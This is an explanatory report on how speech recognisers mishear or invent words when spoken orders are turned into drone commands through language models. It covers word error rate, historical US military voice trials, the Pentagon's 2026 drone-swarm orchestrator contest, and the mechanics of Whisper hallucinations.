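# Speech recognition errors and invented transcripts in spoken military tasking

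## How a spoken order becomes a machine instruction

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text, as in captions and dictation. Engineers now also join it to large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can turn an ordinary sentence into an instruction for other software. Armed forces are interested in the combination because an operator who can talk to a drone does not have to look away from a map or video feed to steer it. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a contest for software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). At least two of the successful entries included an OpenAI model to translate voice commands into digital instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice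 technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026).

A speech recogniser converts the commander's words into text, called a transcript. The language model usually receives only this transcript, not the audio, so any mistake in it reaches the model as if the commander had said it.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a platoon leader says into a radio, "Drone two, hold at the ridge." The microphone picks up the voice along with wind, an engine, rotors and somebody else talking. Noise can easily cover a single consonant, which is the only difference between "ridge" and "bridge".

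The order then goes out by radio. On many systems, the user cannot transmit immediately after pressing the button, because the network has to assign a channel and the devices have to switch on. *Mission Critical Voice Communications*, a post by an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines access delay as the shortest time a user must wait before speaking to avoid losing the start of the message. The post takes an example from Dereck Orr, chief of the institute's public-safety communications research division, in which a first responder says "Don't shoot" too early and listeners could hear only "shoot". If the platoon leader makes the same mistake, known as push-to-talk clipping, the radio transmits "hold at the ridge" without the name of the unit that should hold. Digital radios also compress speech with a codec, which keeps what a human listener needs to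 follow the words and discards much of the rest, and a weak signal can remove pieces from the middle of the message.

The receiving end often has a voice activity detector, a small program that decides whether a stretch of audio contains speech. If it is too strict, it discards a quietly spoken "drone", and if it is too lax, it passes engine noise to the recogniser, which may transcribe the noise as words.

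The recogniser then writes the transcript. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) ran a chain of this kind on synthetic voices in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*. Their logs showed that the recogniser had transcribed "two" as "to" or "too", "drone" as "drawn", "drown" or "room", and "drone two" as "drone tool".

Last, the language model turns the transcript into a structured command that other software can read. In the design by Ameri and colleagues, a command has four parts: an action from a closed list of thirteen, the drone or team it addresses, optional parameters such as a location, and a confidence value between 0 and 1. The platoon leader's order would become something like SUSPEND (the drone hovers where it is), drone two, ridge, 0.9. Ordinary planning software, with no language model in it, then carries out the command.

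The language model can correct some of the recogniser's mistakes. In this design, it is instructed to replace words that match nothing on the permitted lists with similar-sounding words that do, and to lower the confidence by at least 0.1 each time. "Drone too" therefore becomes "drone two". But if the recogniser writes "drone three" when the operator said "drone two", the model makes no correction, because "drone three" is also on the list. The confidence stays high because it rates the interpretation of the text, not how well the text matches the sound. Human radio users guard against such errors with readback, in which the receiver repeats the message and the sender listens for mistakes. A machine can also read an order back, though this takes a few seconds and some of the operator's attention.

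### Kinds of recogniser

Recognisers differ mainly in how much the words already written influence the next one. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the software gives each short slice of audio its own probabilities over the possible letters, and in the basic form the letter chosen for one slice has no effect on its neighbours. A transducer also processes the sound in order, but adds a small network that takes the previously written symbol as input. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) describes it as a natural fit for streaming, where text has to appear while the speaker is still talking. An encoder-decoder model such as OpenAI's Whisper converts a whole stretch of audio into an internal representation, and its decoder writes the text piece by piece using that representation and the text so far. The decoder can draw on any part of the utterance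 at each step, which gives it considerably more flexibility, according to *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020). The newest type, which includes Qwen3-ASR and Granite-Speech, feeds the audio representation into a large language model already trained on text alone. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) treat CTC, encoder-decoder and language-model recognisers as three generations, each with a deeper language prior, meaning the model's expectation of what people say before it takes the audio into account. A language prior is useful when static covers half a word, but it is also one reason a decoder can write sentences that nobody spoke.

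### Four kinds of fault

To score a transcript, a program lines it up with the correct text, called the reference, and finds the smallest number of one-word changes that would turn one into the other. If the reference is "Drone two, hold at the ridge", a substitution might replace a word ("Drone two, hold at the bridge"), a deletion might drop one ("Drone, hold at the ridge"), and an insertion might add one ("Drone two, hold fire at the ridge"). The insertion in this example turns an order about position into an order about shooting.

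The fourth fault is the hallucinated transcript, which is fluent text that corresponds to nothing said in the audio. For example, the platoon leader may keep the button down for a few seconds after speaking, and the recogniser may transcribe the engine noise as "Thank you for watching". One variety is the repetition loop, in which the recogniser keeps writing the same word or phrase. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a study of Dutch speech recognition for older adults, gives the example "Welcome to Amsterdam to Amsterdam to Amsterdam", and distinguishes both from ordinary mishearings such as "the sky" for "this guy".

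An alignment program counts the substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate a transcript from the reference, but it cannot determine where the words came from. It therefore records a hallucinated sentence as substitutions and insertions, and someone has to decide, by listening or by applying a rule, that the words have no basis in the audio.

Studies differ on which transcription errors count as hallucinations. Ginjala and colleagues use the term for a case in which the speaker said "grow sea monkeys" and Whisper wrote "go and see what happens". The Dutch study reserves the word for text with no relation to the reference in sound or meaning. Under that definition, this error might well be a mishearing, because the two phrases sound rather alike.

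Automatic rules have the same problem. The main rule in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) flags a transcript when none of its four-word sequences appears in the reference. "Drone two, hold at the ridge" contains three such sequences, all of which include "hold", so the rule would flag a transcript whose only error was "fold" for "hold". The paper's validation showed that the rule flags far more than strict hallucinations, so the paper reports a "divergence rate" instead. Hallucination rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same test, and often they did not.

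### Word error rate and its limits

The standard measure of a recogniser is word error rate, or WER:

$$WER = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. The platoon leader's order has six words. If the transcript reads "Drone hold at a ridge now", the recogniser has deleted "two", substituted "a" for "the" and inserted "now", so the WER is 3/6, or 50%.

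Other transcripts of the same order score as follows.

| Transcript | S | D | I | WER | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone two, hold at a ridge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16.7% | None |
| Drone three, hold at the ridge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16.7% | Wrong drone holds |
| Drone two, hold fire at the ridge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16.7% | Different action |
| Hold at the ridge | 0 | 2 | 0 | 33.3% | No addressee |
| Drone two, hold at the ridge at the ridge at the ridge at the ridge | 0 | 0 | 9 | 150% | Probably none |

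The transcript with the worst word error rate (WER) is among the least dangerous, and the error that sends the order to another aircraft raises WER by the same amount as writing "a" for "the". WER was not designed to measure the consequences of errors. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) give the example of the command "Set the temperature to 22". Changing "the" to "a" and changing "22" to "32" are both single substitutions, but only the second changes the temperature. They argue for checking whether the final action matches the original request, and they measure which kinds of word do the most damage when misrecognized.

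Small scoring choices also change the WER. Researchers usually normalise both texts first to remove differences such as capital letters. Wang and colleagues lowercase the words and delete punctuation but leave numbers as they are, so "Drone 2" would count as an error against "Drone two". They then divide all the errors in the test set by all the reference words. Averaging the score of each message separately gives far more weight to short messages, and military orders are often short. If "Abort" is transcribed as "Abort the", for example, the WER is 100%. *HALAS* (2026), which covers a collection of recogniser output in which people marked the hallucinations, attributes the peaks in its error scores at multiples of 100% to the many short clips in the collection.

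Word error rate (WER) is undefined when nobody speaks, because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) counts any text produced from such audio as a hallucination, so nobody has to judge where the words came from. The usual measure is then the share of non-speech clips for which the recogniser writes something. *AURA* (2026) reports two versions of this rate. One counts any output, including a stray full stop, and the other counts only what remains after normalisation, so it can never be higher. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) sets its hallucination limit separately from its WER ceilings, and allows no transcripts on a fixed set of silent and noisy clips. Separate limits matter for radio because a stuck button or an open channel can feed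 a recogniser long stretches without speech, and a low WER on spoken messages is no evidence of what the recogniser will do with them.

### Cascades and speech language models

In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a separate language model acts on it. The alternative is a speech language model, which takes the audio directly and answers or acts without a separate transcript. Its appeal is that audio carries information that text leaves out, such as emphasis and emotion, and that transcription errors cannot be passed on to the model.

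Whether current models deliver this is in dispute. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, argued that when the transcript already holds all the information a task needs, a speech language model should behave like a cascade and make the same errors. He tested this by comparing three speech models with cascades that paired Whisper with each model's own underlying language model, to control for differences in reasoning ability. One of them, Ultravox, agreed with its matching cascade almost perfectly on sorting news stories by topic (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In one case both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue that the question was about Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. Billa also found that the words of the transcript emerged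 in the intermediate layers of two of the speech models, and that the models needed this internal text to do their tasks. Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, diverged considerably from its cascade but was no more accurate.

The speech models did worse in noise. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2 points ahead of a Whisper cascade at judging the sentiment of a sentence to 5.6 points behind when a babble of other voices was as loud as the speaker, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 decibels.

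*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports a contrary result. On spoken questions in Korean, the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B outperformed a cascade of Whisper and a closely matched language model at every noise level. Its lead grew with the noise, reaching 0.112 on the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1) at −10 decibels. The paper describes the result as preliminary because it tested only one speech model. The two studies may differ because of the language, the models or the task, and neither used orders to machines. In an order like the platoon leader's, nearly everything that matters is in the words, and by Billa's argument this is where a speech model has the least to gain. Removing the transcript would also take away a line of text that an operator can check before the drone moves and an investigator can read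 afterwards.

### Why military speech is hard to transcribe

Noise covers the voice and also changes how people speak, partly without their meaning to, which is called the Lombard effect. Bořil (2008), in *Robust Speech Recognition*, a doctoral thesis on Czech recordings, explains that recognisers usually learn from neutral speech, so the altered voice no longer matches what they learned. Adding engine noise to recordings made in a quiet room does not reproduce this change in the voice. Fear, exertion and a heavy mental load also alter speech. So does accent, and allied units on one channel may have a dozen different accents.

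In a long sentence, a recogniser can use the surrounding words to settle a doubtful one, but an order such as "Drone two, hold" offers almost no such help. In a grid reference or call sign, one digit is about as likely as any other, so context cannot recover a lost digit. Units choose codewords because outsiders would not expect them, so a recogniser with a strong language prior will tend to replace them with common words that sound similar.

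### Where the evidence comes from

The evidence includes accounts of military trials, programme documents, and studies of how recognisers work internally. Some researchers degrade clean speech in controlled ways, some transcribe recordings of real radio traffic, and others audit the transcripts of software already in use. A smaller group traces errors from the audio to the final instruction.

Most of the evidence is civilian. Armed forces have good reason to keep recordings of real orders secret, because they reveal call signs, positions and procedures, while civilian researchers can download thousands of hours of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The Pentagon had not named the companies in its drone contest when the Los Angeles Times reported on it in February 2026. Even research with military involvement may use civilian audio: a researcher at the US Air Force Research Laboratory co-wrote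 the study by Ginjala and colleagues, but its test recordings are public collections of civilian speech. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) observes that researchers still evaluate voice control of drones through language models largely in controlled or simulated settings.

Police and fire services are the closest civilian equivalent, since their crews use push-to-talk radios and talk over sirens and engines. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), a paper on public-safety radio, says that controlled environments typically cannot emulate deployed systems and their channels. An infantry platoon may also face an opponent who is jamming the channel, which a fire crew seldom does.

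## What militaries have tested and announced

US military laboratories have published error rates for speech recognisers since at least the 1980s, nearly all from machines that accepted a short list of fixed phrases. The drone software the Pentagon is now sponsoring has to accept ordinary sentences, and the department has not yet published an error rate for it. The older accuracy figures do not carry over to the new systems, but the trials are still worth reading because they involved soldiers, pilots and real cockpit noise, which most civilian studies lack. All of the work described here is American, so it does not show how other countries' systems perform in their own languages.

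### Twenty soldiers and a tactical display

Many early recognisers had to learn each user's voice. The user spoke the commands in advance, a step called enrolment, and the software stored the sound patterns and compared later speech with them. In *The Effects of User's Training*, Smyth (1991) tested how well 20 enlisted men could use such a recogniser at the US Army's Human Engineering Laboratory. Over five days, the men used short spoken phrases to look up and change data about the symbols on a tactical display.

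Most of the men had little difficulty, but seven (35%) struggled to make the machine recognise their speech in the first session. Those seven needed at least two sessions to reach their best performance, which never matched that of the others. After full training, the average recognition accuracy was 89%. Accuracy fell when the men relied on voice patterns from the previous day instead of enrolling again. Sometimes the machine failed several times in a row on the same speaker, which Smyth attributed to subtle voice changes that the speaker apparently did not notice.

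Smyth investigated why military results were worse than those from industry. Two earlier studies of military tasks had measured recognition accuracy of 76% and 86%, while car factories reported 97% to 99%. Factory inspectors had several weeks of practice, and the phrase they needed most often was "no fault", whereas a soldier uses the whole vocabulary more evenly. Five days of practice did not raise the military results to the industrial level.

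The men worked at their own pace, so the experiment could show how much results vary between people, but not much about orders given in a hurry. The 35% figure is also dated, since current recognisers generally need no enrolment. The runs of failures may be a more lasting problem. An operator's voice changed by fear or fatigue will probably stay changed for a while, so repeating a misheard order may produce the same mistake.

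### Recordings from the cockpit

The Air Force's tests added engine noise and acceleration. Barry and Williamson (2004), in *Performance Assessment of DynaSpeak Speech Recognition System on Inflight Databases*, evaluated DynaSpeak, a recogniser that the research institute SRI had built for handheld computers and other small devices. They ran it on recordings from three earlier sets of test flights rather than in flight.

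In the first set, eleven pilots read phrases such as "change radar mode to weather" from a small screen, both in a quiet room and in the back of an OV-10A, a twin-engined turboprop. The aircraft was parked, in level flight or in a spiral dive at three times normal gravity. Pilots could read 15 to 20 phrases in each dive before the aircraft had to climb again. The second set used an OV-10D, with the speakers wearing oxygen masks, and the third used a modified F-16 fighter called VISTA. The word error rates (WER) with the best settings for each set were as follows.

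| Recordings | Speakers | Vocabulary | WER on the ground | WER in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-10A, boom microphone | 11 pilots | 61 words and phrases | 0.65% | 2.45% |
| OV-10D, oxygen mask | 12 men | 48 words and phrases | 0.86% | 1.5% |
| VISTA F-16 | Test pilots on 12 flights | 35 words | Not tested | 1.99% |

The average word error rate (WER) in the OV-10A was only slightly higher in dives (2.84%) than in level flight (2.20%). But with a different model and setting, one pilot had a WER of 42% in the dives, where his voice was weaker than the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, of about −3 decibels). Another pilot had a WER of 6% at almost the same SNR, so the noise level alone does not predict which pilots' orders the system will get wrong.

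These low rates depended on a strict grammar, a file that defines every sequence of words the recogniser may return. After the word "range", for example, the OV-10A grammar allowed only seven values, including "forty" and "eighty". DynaSpeak could confuse those two, but it could not return a sentence about something else. At the best setting for these recordings, it made 741 errors in 48,141 words, including 710 substitutions.

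Even with a grammar, the recogniser could add words that nobody had spoken. Barry and Williamson varied the parameter that controls the balance between inserted and deleted words. When they raised it from −100 to +200 on the same OV-10D recordings, insertions rose from 9 to 434 and the WER from 1.13% to 10.77%. The inserted words all came from the cockpit vocabulary, whereas the text that present-day recognisers invent is not limited to such a vocabulary.

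The evaluation favoured DynaSpeak in two ways. The OV-10 speakers read prompts aloud, and Barry and Williamson note that people usually pronounce prompts more clearly than spontaneous speech. The researchers also chose the best settings after scoring the same recordings, so a system with its settings fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

The VISTA flights came closest to real use. The aircraft carried another recogniser, which let pilots change display modes and ask for their altitude or fuel by voice. Pilots were meant to spend 10 to 15 minutes of each flight on speech, but they kept using it for the whole sortie. That is decent evidence that voice control helps busy pilots, at least when there are few commands and mistakes are easy to correct.

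### Calling for artillery by voice

*The Requirements and Applications of Speech Recognition Technology* (Reed, 2004) compared speech with typing at Fort Benning, Georgia. Eighteen people entered a scripted call for fire, a request for artillery, into an early version of the Army's battlefield messaging software. The message included the type of fire, the enemy's kind, number and location, a target number and the type of munition. Each person entered it three times with a keyboard and trackball, three times in continuous speech and three times in speech with a pause after every word.

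| Method | Errors | Total entries | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and trackball | 5 | 913 | 0.5% |
| Continuous speech | 14 | 904 | 1.5% |
| Speech with pauses | 68 | 850 | 8.0% |

Manual entry took 92% longer than continuous speech when nobody made a mistake, and 74% longer including the time spent correcting errors. However, continuous speech had nearly three times as many errors. Pausing between words was the worst method because people kept slipping back into normal speech, which the recogniser could not handle.

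Reed regarded this as a hard test for speech because the participants were sitting still, and typing is much harder in a moving vehicle. He is probably right about the typing, but speech recognition is also easier in a static laboratory than in a vehicle with its engine running. Participants corrected errors by repeating the command, so they first had to notice the mistake, and they had the message on a screen in front of them, unlike a soldier watching for the enemy. Reed does not report whether any message still contained an error when the participant sent it, which would be the most useful result for judging requests for artillery.

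Speaking does not always save time, either. Smyth, summarising earlier work in helicopters, wrote that voice commands lengthened tasks and that pilots' opinions ranged "from enthusiastic to tolerant". Speech may save time on slow manual tasks, such as filling in a two-page form with a trackball, but not on quick ones, such as turning a familiar knob.

In his account of the preceding two decades, Reed also describes the noise the military had to overcome. The cabin of a Black Hawk helicopter reaches 103 to 107 decibels, and commercial recognisers became unreliable at 80. Filtering out the noise helped little, but mixing recorded noise into the enrolment samples worked, because the stored patterns then resembled speech in a helicopter. In the first version of this approach, people enrolled in the noise itself, and accuracy rose from the low 70s to over 95%. According to Reed, the later system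 could tolerate steady noise of up to 115 decibels, but his team had not designed it for nearby weapons fire. He also claimed that the technology, which his own organisation had developed, could meet 90% of current needs, but he gave no measurement to support this.

In the Army's test helicopter, the pilot began each command with the activation phrase "Vic on", and after a complete command the system replied with what it had understood, such as "backup pump on". If it missed a word, it immediately repeated the last word it had recognised, and the pilot had to say only the rest. This kind of readback is relevant to any spoken order and needs no screen. It works best when the system detects that it has missed something. If the recogniser has written the wrong word with high confidence, the readback will sound just as fluent, and only an attentive pilot will catch the error.

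### Radio links and naval jargon

George, Goodman and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, put a radio between the speaker and the recogniser, which none of these trials did. *Robust Speech Recognition over Narrowband Communications Channels in Tactical Battlefield Environments* describes their system, which let a commander in the field ask questions of a database at a headquarters. A codec compressed the speech, which travelled over a low-capacity tactical network to a recogniser that transcribed it. A program turned the transcript into a database query, and the system spoke the answer back to the commander.

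This has the same structure as the platoon leader's order to a drone, with a query in place of a structured command. Earlier attempts to recognise speech over such links had failed, and George and colleagues credited their better result to advances in speech processing and recognition. They call performance in tactical noise "quite good", but their abstract gives no error rate, so the result shows that such a chain can work but not how often it fails. A misheard question returns the wrong information, whereas a misheard order may move an aircraft.

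Speech recognisers can also be unreliable on military vocabulary. The Naval Surface Warfare Center's *Performance in Noise* (2021), a set of slides about a proposed aid for sailors in noisy control rooms, ranked six off-the-shelf recognisers on naval speech mixed with various noises. All six gave inconsistent results on Navy-specific acronyms. Dragon, a commercial dictation program, ranked first overall because it could interpret abbreviations spelled out letter by letter, but Deep Speech, a neural network recogniser, did better in loud noise. The researchers had not fully examined the phonetic alphabet ("alpha", "bravo") or spoken numbers, both common in military orders, and they listed ideal microphone performance among the test's limitations.

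### From fixed phrases to ordinary sentences

Around the time of these trials, the Army began to ask for more than fixed commands. Bass (2006), in *Advancing Noise Robust Automatic Speech Recognition for Command and Control Applications*, dates the change to about 2002, after which systems were supposed to understand phrases and whole sentences and reply in conversation. Bass, an Army colonel, thought the technology was far from ready. Recognisers with a vocabulary of around 80,000 words were about 90% accurate in a quiet office, already too low for most office workers, and less than 50% accurate in industrial or military noise.

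That seems to contradict the results from the OV-10 and VISTA aircraft, where the WER in flight was about 2%. The main difference is probably vocabulary size. A recogniser choosing among 35 words can work with a poor signal, but one choosing among 80,000 will find many words that fit the sound about equally well. Bass similarly concluded that in battlefield noise the systems of the day could work only for narrow sets of commands. His example of a success was the Phraselator, a handheld translator that matched English speech to one of several thousand stored phrases.

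Recognisers have improved greatly since 2006, so the 50% figure should not be applied to current ones. But losing the fixed grammar still matters. A laboratory can test every phrase on a fixed list, and the Air Force had the OV-10A pilots read all 91 prompts on the ground and in level flight, though only some of them in the dives. Nobody can test every sentence a commander might say. A fixed list also lets the software reject sounds that match nothing on it. A recogniser that accepts any sentence has no such check, and may turn a burst of noise into a plausible order.

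Designers can restore some of the limits at a later stage, as Ameri and colleagues did with their closed list of actions. A misheard order can still become a different permitted one, an error that also remained with the cockpit grammars.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator contest

The largest public programme of this kind is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest, which offers up to $100 million in prizes. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) described the orchestrator as a layer of technology that translates a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic [touch] input into machine execution".

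The military wants voice control partly because soldiers need their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings, and most people talk faster than they type. That argument has hardly changed since the helicopter trials. The military also wants one person to direct many drones. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* explains that commanders don't have enough soldiers to assign one to every drone, as Ukrainian units do. One person cannot steer every machine in a large mixed group by hand, so the operator has to give broader orders. These orders can be spoken, though the contest also allows text, which avoids speech recognition altogether.

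The instructions to companies show what these orders might look like. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reports that the software must understand commands such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Another example tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Both are harder than anything in the cockpit trials. A misheard digit in the first changes which vehicles move. If the recogniser drops "unless" and what follows from the second, the remaining text is still a sensible order to wait, and nothing in the text the language model receives would indicate that a condition is missing.

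The software must also handle lost connections, because an enemy may jam the signal or a hill may block it, and it may eventually have to run without the cloud. That could affect transcription, since the largest speech recognisers need more computing power than a small vehicle or a soldier can easily carry. Breaking Defense judged that voice control was probably the hardest part of the project. It also reported that one company, Primordial, said it had tested voice-operated drones in the field for Army special operators, but the report gave no error rates.

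DIU organised the contest as a series of increasingly difficult rounds, called sprints. Companies must pass each one to enter the next, and those that succeed can move directly to follow-on contracts. Entries closed on 25 January, and the first tests were to begin within ten days of a company's selection.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with two of the defence companies selected to compete, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two of them said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or choosing targets. This limited role does not remove the risk from transcription errors, because if the translation names the wrong drone or place, the software that operates the swarm will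 carry out the mistaken instruction.

Google was also among the successful applicants, but it told the government on 11 February that it would not continue. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported this in April. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg had seen. The article did not link the withdrawal to the accuracy of speech recognition.

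Breaking Defense had expected the rounds to take about six months. Newsroom America reported that on 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the department announced that the programme had advanced and said it would publish the results when the contest ended. Neither that statement nor DIU's launch announcement gives a minimum or measured recognition accuracy. The parts of the instructions that Breaking Defense quoted cover commands and connections, not error rates.

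The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that evaluators test the entries live and consider whether each one reduces the operator's workload and works with different kinds of vehicle. These measures are reasonable, but they could hide a transcription problem. An operator may find the software much less tiring than flying drones by hand even if it sends one order in fifty to the wrong vehicle. Judging the voice component would require knowing how many spoken orders became the correct structured command, and how many errors the operator caught before a vehicle moved. If the department publishes only a ranking of companies, neither figure will be available.

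The officials in charge have voiced concern about operators losing track of what the machines are doing. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at the launch, said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". The instructions to companies require the software to show the state of communications realistically, "preventing false assumptions of control". The immediate concern is a lost radio link, but a misheard order has the same effect. For example, the operator might believe that drone two is holding at the ridge when drone three received the order.

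An operator may have little time to notice such a mistake between giving an order and seeing its result. In a separate Pentagon experiment on 8 January, one operator designated the targets and left the details to the software, and a formation of four drones then struck three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. Breaking Defense does not mention spoken orders in that experiment.

### No publicly known incidents

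There appears to be no public report of a military incident caused by a transcription error, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is small.

Armed forces have had few opportunities for an incident caused by a speech recognition error, because military recognisers have done minor jobs for most of their history. Smyth wrote in 1991 that helicopters used them only for non-urgent tasks, such as controlling the radios. If the machine misheard, the pilot repeated the command or used the manual control, and nobody would have written a report. Systems that might turn a free-form sentence into the movement of a group of drones were still in competition in November 2026.

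A transcription error could also cause an incident without anyone recognising it. If a drone flies to the wrong place, investigators may blame the operator, the navigation or the radio link. The transcript alone would show a clear order that the drone obeyed. To find the error, investigators would have to compare the transcript with the original audio, which is lost if the system keeps only the text. Even if they found the cause, the armed forces might classify the result, just as they restrict recordings of real orders.

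The lack of reports shows neither that the systems are safe nor that accidents have been hidden, since it would be expected if the systems were safe or if they were unsafe but hardly used. It would become informative once many units routinely used spoken orders, kept the audio and had to report errors, including those an operator caught in time.

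## Why speech recognisers write words that were not spoken

The recognisers in the cockpit trials could return only what their grammars allowed, whereas OpenAI's Whisper can write any sentence, including one that nobody said. The Decoder's *Yes, generative AI for audio can and will hallucinate* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model combines transcribing the audio with predicting the next word from a general knowledge of language. Both usually lead to the same word when the audio is clear, but when it is poor, the prediction may supply the word by itself.

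### From sound to text in Whisper

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio and its accompanying transcripts. The model takes in exactly 30 seconds of audio at a time, so software splits longer recordings and pads shorter ones with silence. If the platoon leader takes two seconds to say "Drone two, hold at the ridge", the other 28 seconds of the input are silence.

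The software first converts the sound into a grid of numbers that gives the energy in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder, a stack of up to 32 neural network layers, turns this grid into 1,500 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds. The decoder gets all its information about the sound from those lists.

The decoder writes the transcript in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, the software takes the likeliest token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the likeliest token is a marker that ends the transcript. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) gives the probability of a whole transcript as a product with one factor for each token:

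$$P(\text{transcript} \mid \mathbf{x}) = P(y_1 \mid \mathbf{x}) \times P(y_2 \mid y_{<2}, \mathbf{x}) \times \dots \times P(y_N \mid y_{<N}, \mathbf{x})$$

Here **x** is the audio, $N$ is the number of tokens, $y_n$ is the nth token and $y_{<n}$ is the text before it. The formula does not set how much weight the audio must have compared with the earlier text.

### When the audio carries little information

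Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

$$P(y_n \mid y_{<n}, \mathbf{x}) \propto P(\mathbf{x} \mid y_{<n}, y_n) \times P(y_n \mid y_{<n})$$

The first term on the right measures how well the audio fits a candidate token. The second is the language prior, the probability of that token given only the text so far. Whisper does not calculate the two terms separately, but the rule shows how a well-trained model should balance them. If the audio fits every candidate equally well, the first term is the same for all of them and cancels out. Only $P(y_n \mid y_{<n})$ remains, so the decoder continues the text as a chatbot would.

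A toy example with fictional numbers shows how this happens gradually. Suppose the decoder has written "Drone two, hold at the", and the only candidates for the next word are "ridge", which the platoon leader said, and "bridge". The prior gives "bridge" 90% and "ridge" 10%, because "bridge" is more common in the training text.

| Audio | Fit of the sound to "ridge" compared with "bridge" | Probability of "ridge" | Probability of "bridge" |
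|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 times better | 85% | 15% |
| Noisy | 3 times better | 25% | 75% |
| No information | The same | 10% | 90% |

When the audio is noisy, the sound still fits "ridge" better than "bridge", but the decoder writes "bridge" because the sound would have to fit "ridge" more than nine times better to overcome the prior. The decoder also gives the wrong word a higher probability when the audio carries no information than it gives the right word when the audio is clear, so a high probability is not evidence that the audio supports the text.

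Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues tested this competition in *Beyond Transcription* (2025), using 700 synthetic recordings. Each contained an unlikely word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 cases (21.8%). Qwen2-Audio, which combines Whisper's encoder with a much larger language model as its decoder, did so in 251 (35.8%). This is consistent with a stronger prior overriding the sound more often, although the models' training also differed.

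An error of this kind can grow into a sentence because each token the decoder writes influences the next. Glazer and colleagues produced this effect artificially by skipping the encoder's upper layers, so the decoder received only partly processed audio. One recording began "Yes, I need repose", and the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom", using its prior to complete the speaker's opening words. A transcript of an order that failed in this way might name the right drone but include an instruction the commander never spoke.

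If this account is right, a recogniser that does not use the text it has already written should invent less. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested one such recogniser, a CTC model, on clips of city noise. The CTC model wrote something for 13.52% of the clips, compared with 99.97% for Whisper large-v3. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differed in training data as well as design.

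This explanation works less well for silence. Silence is good evidence that nobody is speaking, so a well-trained model should write nothing. Whisper also doesn't ignore the sound completely, since the prior alone would be unlikely to produce "dog" for a barking dog. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* lists examples in which a barking dog was transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog", a car horn as "the train is coming up" and an idling engine as "so".

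Glazer and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal values of Whisper's decoder for 800 clips, half of them without speech. It separated the two groups perfectly in layers 10 to 28. The classifier used the values at the last token, after Whisper had written its text, so it may have partly detected the difference between a typical invented phrase and a real sentence. Even so, Whisper probably has the information that a clip contains no speech but fails to turn it into an empty transcript.

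### Why the decoder does not stop

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to produce a special "no speech" marker for segments without speech, but they used only a sample of those segments, so the model had relatively little practice at writing nothing. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) is not quite accurate in arguing that Whisper has no token for silence, and that the decoder therefore has to end the output itself, which is what it does worst.

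Whisper's software records the marker's probability but still lets the decoder write its text. It then discards the text only if the marker's probability was above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens was below −1 (about 37% per token). Radford and colleagues added the second condition because the marker alone was not reliable enough.

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain that invented text still gets past the filters because the decoder often gives it high probabilities and the "no speech" score is often low. A stock phrase gets an especially high average probability, because after "Thank you for" the word "watching" is nearly certain whatever the audio contains.

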